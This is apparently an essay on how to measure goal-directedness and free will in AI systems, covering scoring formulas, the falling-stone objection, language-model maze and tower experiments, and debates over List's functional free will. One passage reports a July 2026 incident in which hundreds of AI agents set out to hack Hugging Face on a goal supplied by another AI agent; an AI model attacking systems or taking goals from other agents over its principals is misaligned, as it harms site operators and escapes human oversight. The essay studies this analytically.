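Something can pursue a goal without being very good at it, so the measure has to allow for different levels of competence. Let *U*(*d*) be the value of option *d* if the system has the supposed goal. The predicted probability that it chooses *d* is

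*q*(*d*) = e^(*βU*(*d*)) / Σ e^(*βU*(*d*′)),

where the sum covers all the options. The number *β* stands for competence. At *β* = 0 every option is equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes almost certain. For a single choice between *n* options, the score is

*G* = max over *β* of the average of [ln *q*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where the average is over the choices the system actually makes. In a series of choices, the scores add up, and the value of each option takes in what it leads to later.

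Suppose a system chooses between two doors and picks the better-paying one 90 times in 100. The most accurate prediction gives that door a probability of 0.9, so

*G* = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| How often it picks the better-paying door | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
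| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The scores go up again at the bottom because a system that nearly always picks the worse door is as unlikely to be doing so by chance as one that nearly always picks the better door. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give negative scores to systems that favour the worse door.

We can read the score as an amount of evidence. At 0.37 nats a choice, ten choices would typically favour the goal over chance by about 40 to 1. Easy goals produce lower scores because success is weaker evidence that anything was trying to achieve it when more routes lead there. In one test, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a grid from one square to three, and the score for the best possible route fell from 37.8 to 16.8.

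The score depends heavily on what the observer decides to measure. If any goal is allowed, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. A system may also get a misleadingly low score because nobody thought to measure what it was pursuing.

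### The falling stone

Orseau and colleagues argue that a falling stone is better described as a device than as something that wants to be lower. Wanting to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path directly.

For a falling stone, a device is the better explanation only if the observer's list of devices includes something like gravity. An observer who knew no physics might reasonably conclude that the stone has a goal. In the grid experiment, the list contained every possible reaction to the square in front, all weighted equally at the start. Suppose an object moves straight down for ten steps towards a balloon below it, with the other balloons out of the way. By the paper's formulas, this path has a probability of about 1 in 286 under the devices and about 1 in 44 under the goals, so the probability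 that the object is an agent is about 87 per cent. If we add "always moves down" to the devices and give it a tenth of their total weight, that probability drops to about 18 per cent.

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the stone more firmly. If a lift beneath the stone carried up anything that landed on it, something that wanted to be lower would avoid the lift if it could, but the stone would fall just as before.

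MacDermott and colleagues' measure works less well for the stone. If we describe the stone as choosing between down and up at each moment, it always chooses down and scores 0.69 nats per choice, the same as a person who always picks the right one of two doors. The measure gives a score of zero whenever a system cannot affect the supposed goal, but this rule doesn't exclude the stone, because the stone's movement affects its height.

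Watching the stone in other situations is more convincing than replying that it has only one option, so that *n* = 1 and the score is ln 1 = 0. That reply decides the matter before we measure anything, and a strict determinist could say the same about a person choosing between doors. If the stone lands on a ledge, it stays there, although moving a few centimetres sideways would let it fall further. Suppose half of its "choices" take place in free fall and half on ledges, with as much to gain from each. It then makes the better choice only half the time and scores 0. James's iron filings would lose their score in the same way if somebody covered the magnet with a card.

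In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such difficulties show that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well the system fits the observer's model of it. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, though they allow that MacDermott and colleagues' zero rule may already exclude it. Their more serious objection is that the goal is hard to specify. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece or any piece, or it may want to relieve its hunger or stop another mouse from getting the cheese. With two mice, each one's best move may also depend on what the other is likely to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

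A score for goal-directedness means nothing until somebody has specified the goal and the options. Once they have, the score has a correct value, just as the distance between two towns does once we decide whether to measure it by road or in a straight line. Experiments can also rule out some possible goals. If a mouse runs to cheese, for example, we can feed it until it is full and see whether it still runs there.

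### Goal-directedness in language models

A system may fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

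Suppose a model has to build tall towers. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If its towers average 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were typically off by about 10%, so it needed several for a fairly reliable estimate. The researchers tested measuring ability separately by having the model estimate the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a harder task with two towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that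 it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. Encouragement made some difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

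The researchers measured only how well the models pursued the goal in their instructions, and acknowledge that training may have given them other goals, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those rather than being lazy. The method also assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If a model made little effort on those too, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

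Dickinson and Balleine counted an animal's behaviour as goal-directed only if it depended on how much the animal wanted the outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied a similar idea to seven language models. Each model did the same task twice, such as writing an essay or a translation. The instructions differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country, and the model preferred one outcome to the other. Judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each had been written for. The models' preferences did not act as incentives to produce better work.

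This seems to count against the idea that the models want what they say they prefer. But a model that always did its best would show no difference either, just as a good surgeon operates as carefully on a stranger as on a friend.

The devaluation test would allow a more direct comparison with animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training a language-model agent through the consequences of its actions, then making the outcome worthless. Researchers could stop rewarding the outcome in a separate phase without telling the agent, or they could tell the agent that it is now worthless. The paper warns that the agent's behaviour alone would reveal little, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. The program that passed Dickinson and Balleine's tests by arithmetic illustrates this.

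### Reading a model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through text mazes one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring the mazes made no significant difference, so the model was apparently responding to the layout rather than just favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

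The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that its training had linked keys with progress in games. If so, the model was rather like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But it made few wrong moves overall and reached the goal in nearly every run.

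The researchers trained a second program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The program identified roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed maze had been the real one. The model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map, which nobody could have discovered from its moves alone.

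The evidence for this is still indirect. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Even if a map can be read from the model's activity, the model may not use it to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the activity to shift the position of the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They consider the causal link an open question.

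Rajcic and Søgaard had been more pessimistic about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program could not identify the task from a network's internal settings. They concluded that networks do not directly encode their goals, but the failure of a few methods on two artificial tasks is weak evidence for such a general claim. Arghal and colleagues studied networks' activity during a task, which seems to make it easier to find out what a network is doing.

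### Functional free will

Even a perfect measure of goals would not settle whether a system with goals has a will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should decide this in much the same way as we decide whether something is an agent, by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternative possibilities. His test does not require the system's algorithms to be indeterministic or depend on whether the system is unpredictable.

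*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, gives his conditions for free will as intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. These conditions apply to the system as a whole, at the level where we talk about beliefs and choices. At that level, a chess program can have several moves open to it, even though its circuits determine which one it will play.

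List thinks that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical question. One reason for doubt is that what a system says may not reflect any stable internal state. For example, if a chatbot's stated opinion of a novel changes with the wording of the question, the chatbot probably has no opinion of the novel. Evidence like that collected by Arghal and colleagues could help settle such cases. List also considers the objection that talk of agency is only a useful shortcut, since AI systems are just mechanisms. A brain is presumably a mechanism too, so the objection works only if brains and computers differ in some further way.

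Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in 2025 after using the ideas of Dennett and List to examine two agents built on language models. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he found that generative AI has goal-directed agency, makes genuine choices and controls its actions, and so meets all three conditions of what he calls functional free will. These conditions concern only what a system can do, not what it feels.

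### Whose goals are they?

Lovelace's complaint that machines only follow orders has modern versions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems get their intentions from outside and have no agency in any meaningful sense. ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers deliberately built in some randomness. Manufacturers change a system that does not serve its purpose, as they would any other tool. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as something that can decide how to pursue goals "it has been given", so a system can meet one of these definitions and not the other.

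An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to say that people supply all of a machine's goals. Hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), they got this goal from another AI agent, and no human had supplied it.

AI agents can pursue goals that no person gave them, but this doesn't show that they have goals of their own, because the agents that joined in still got their goal from outside.

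People get many of their goals from outside too. Nobody decides to enjoy sugar, and children pick up ambitions from their parents. If a will requires goals with no outside source, people have no will either. It is more reasonable to require that an agent can take up, compare and drop goals for itself.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five language models choose which goals to pursue. The people explored gradually, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This suggests that these models do not select goals as people do. It is weaker evidence that they cannot select goals at all, since we would expect identically trained copies to have similar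 preferences.

### If nothing is felt

The other main reply to List and Martela is that an AI system might meet all their conditions and feel nothing. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites experiments by Shepherd (2015), in which people credited robots with free will only if they presumed the robots were conscious. It also cites Nahmias and colleagues (2019), who found that emotions such as guilt, pride and regret help explain this judgement.

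These findings are about what people mean by "free will". They make it fair to ask why List uses the term for something that needs no awareness, but they can't show that choosing between alternatives requires awareness. List can also accept that a system feels nothing and still say that it has free will. In that case, free will in his sense, like volition in Chadderdon's, doesn't guarantee a mind.

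Researchers could look for evidence of consciousness inside the system. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" in the brain that makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A structure that did the same job in a language model would be good evidence of what Pernu calls access consciousness, because the model could use a single piece of information in many ways. It would be evidence of experience only if the theory is true and also applies to things very unlike brains.

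Much of the support for theories of this kind comes from experiments that compare people's reports of what they did or did not see with activity in their brains. Researchers cannot easily repeat these experiments on a language model. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about experience, so it could produce convincing reports of seeing and feeling whether or not it was aware of anything.
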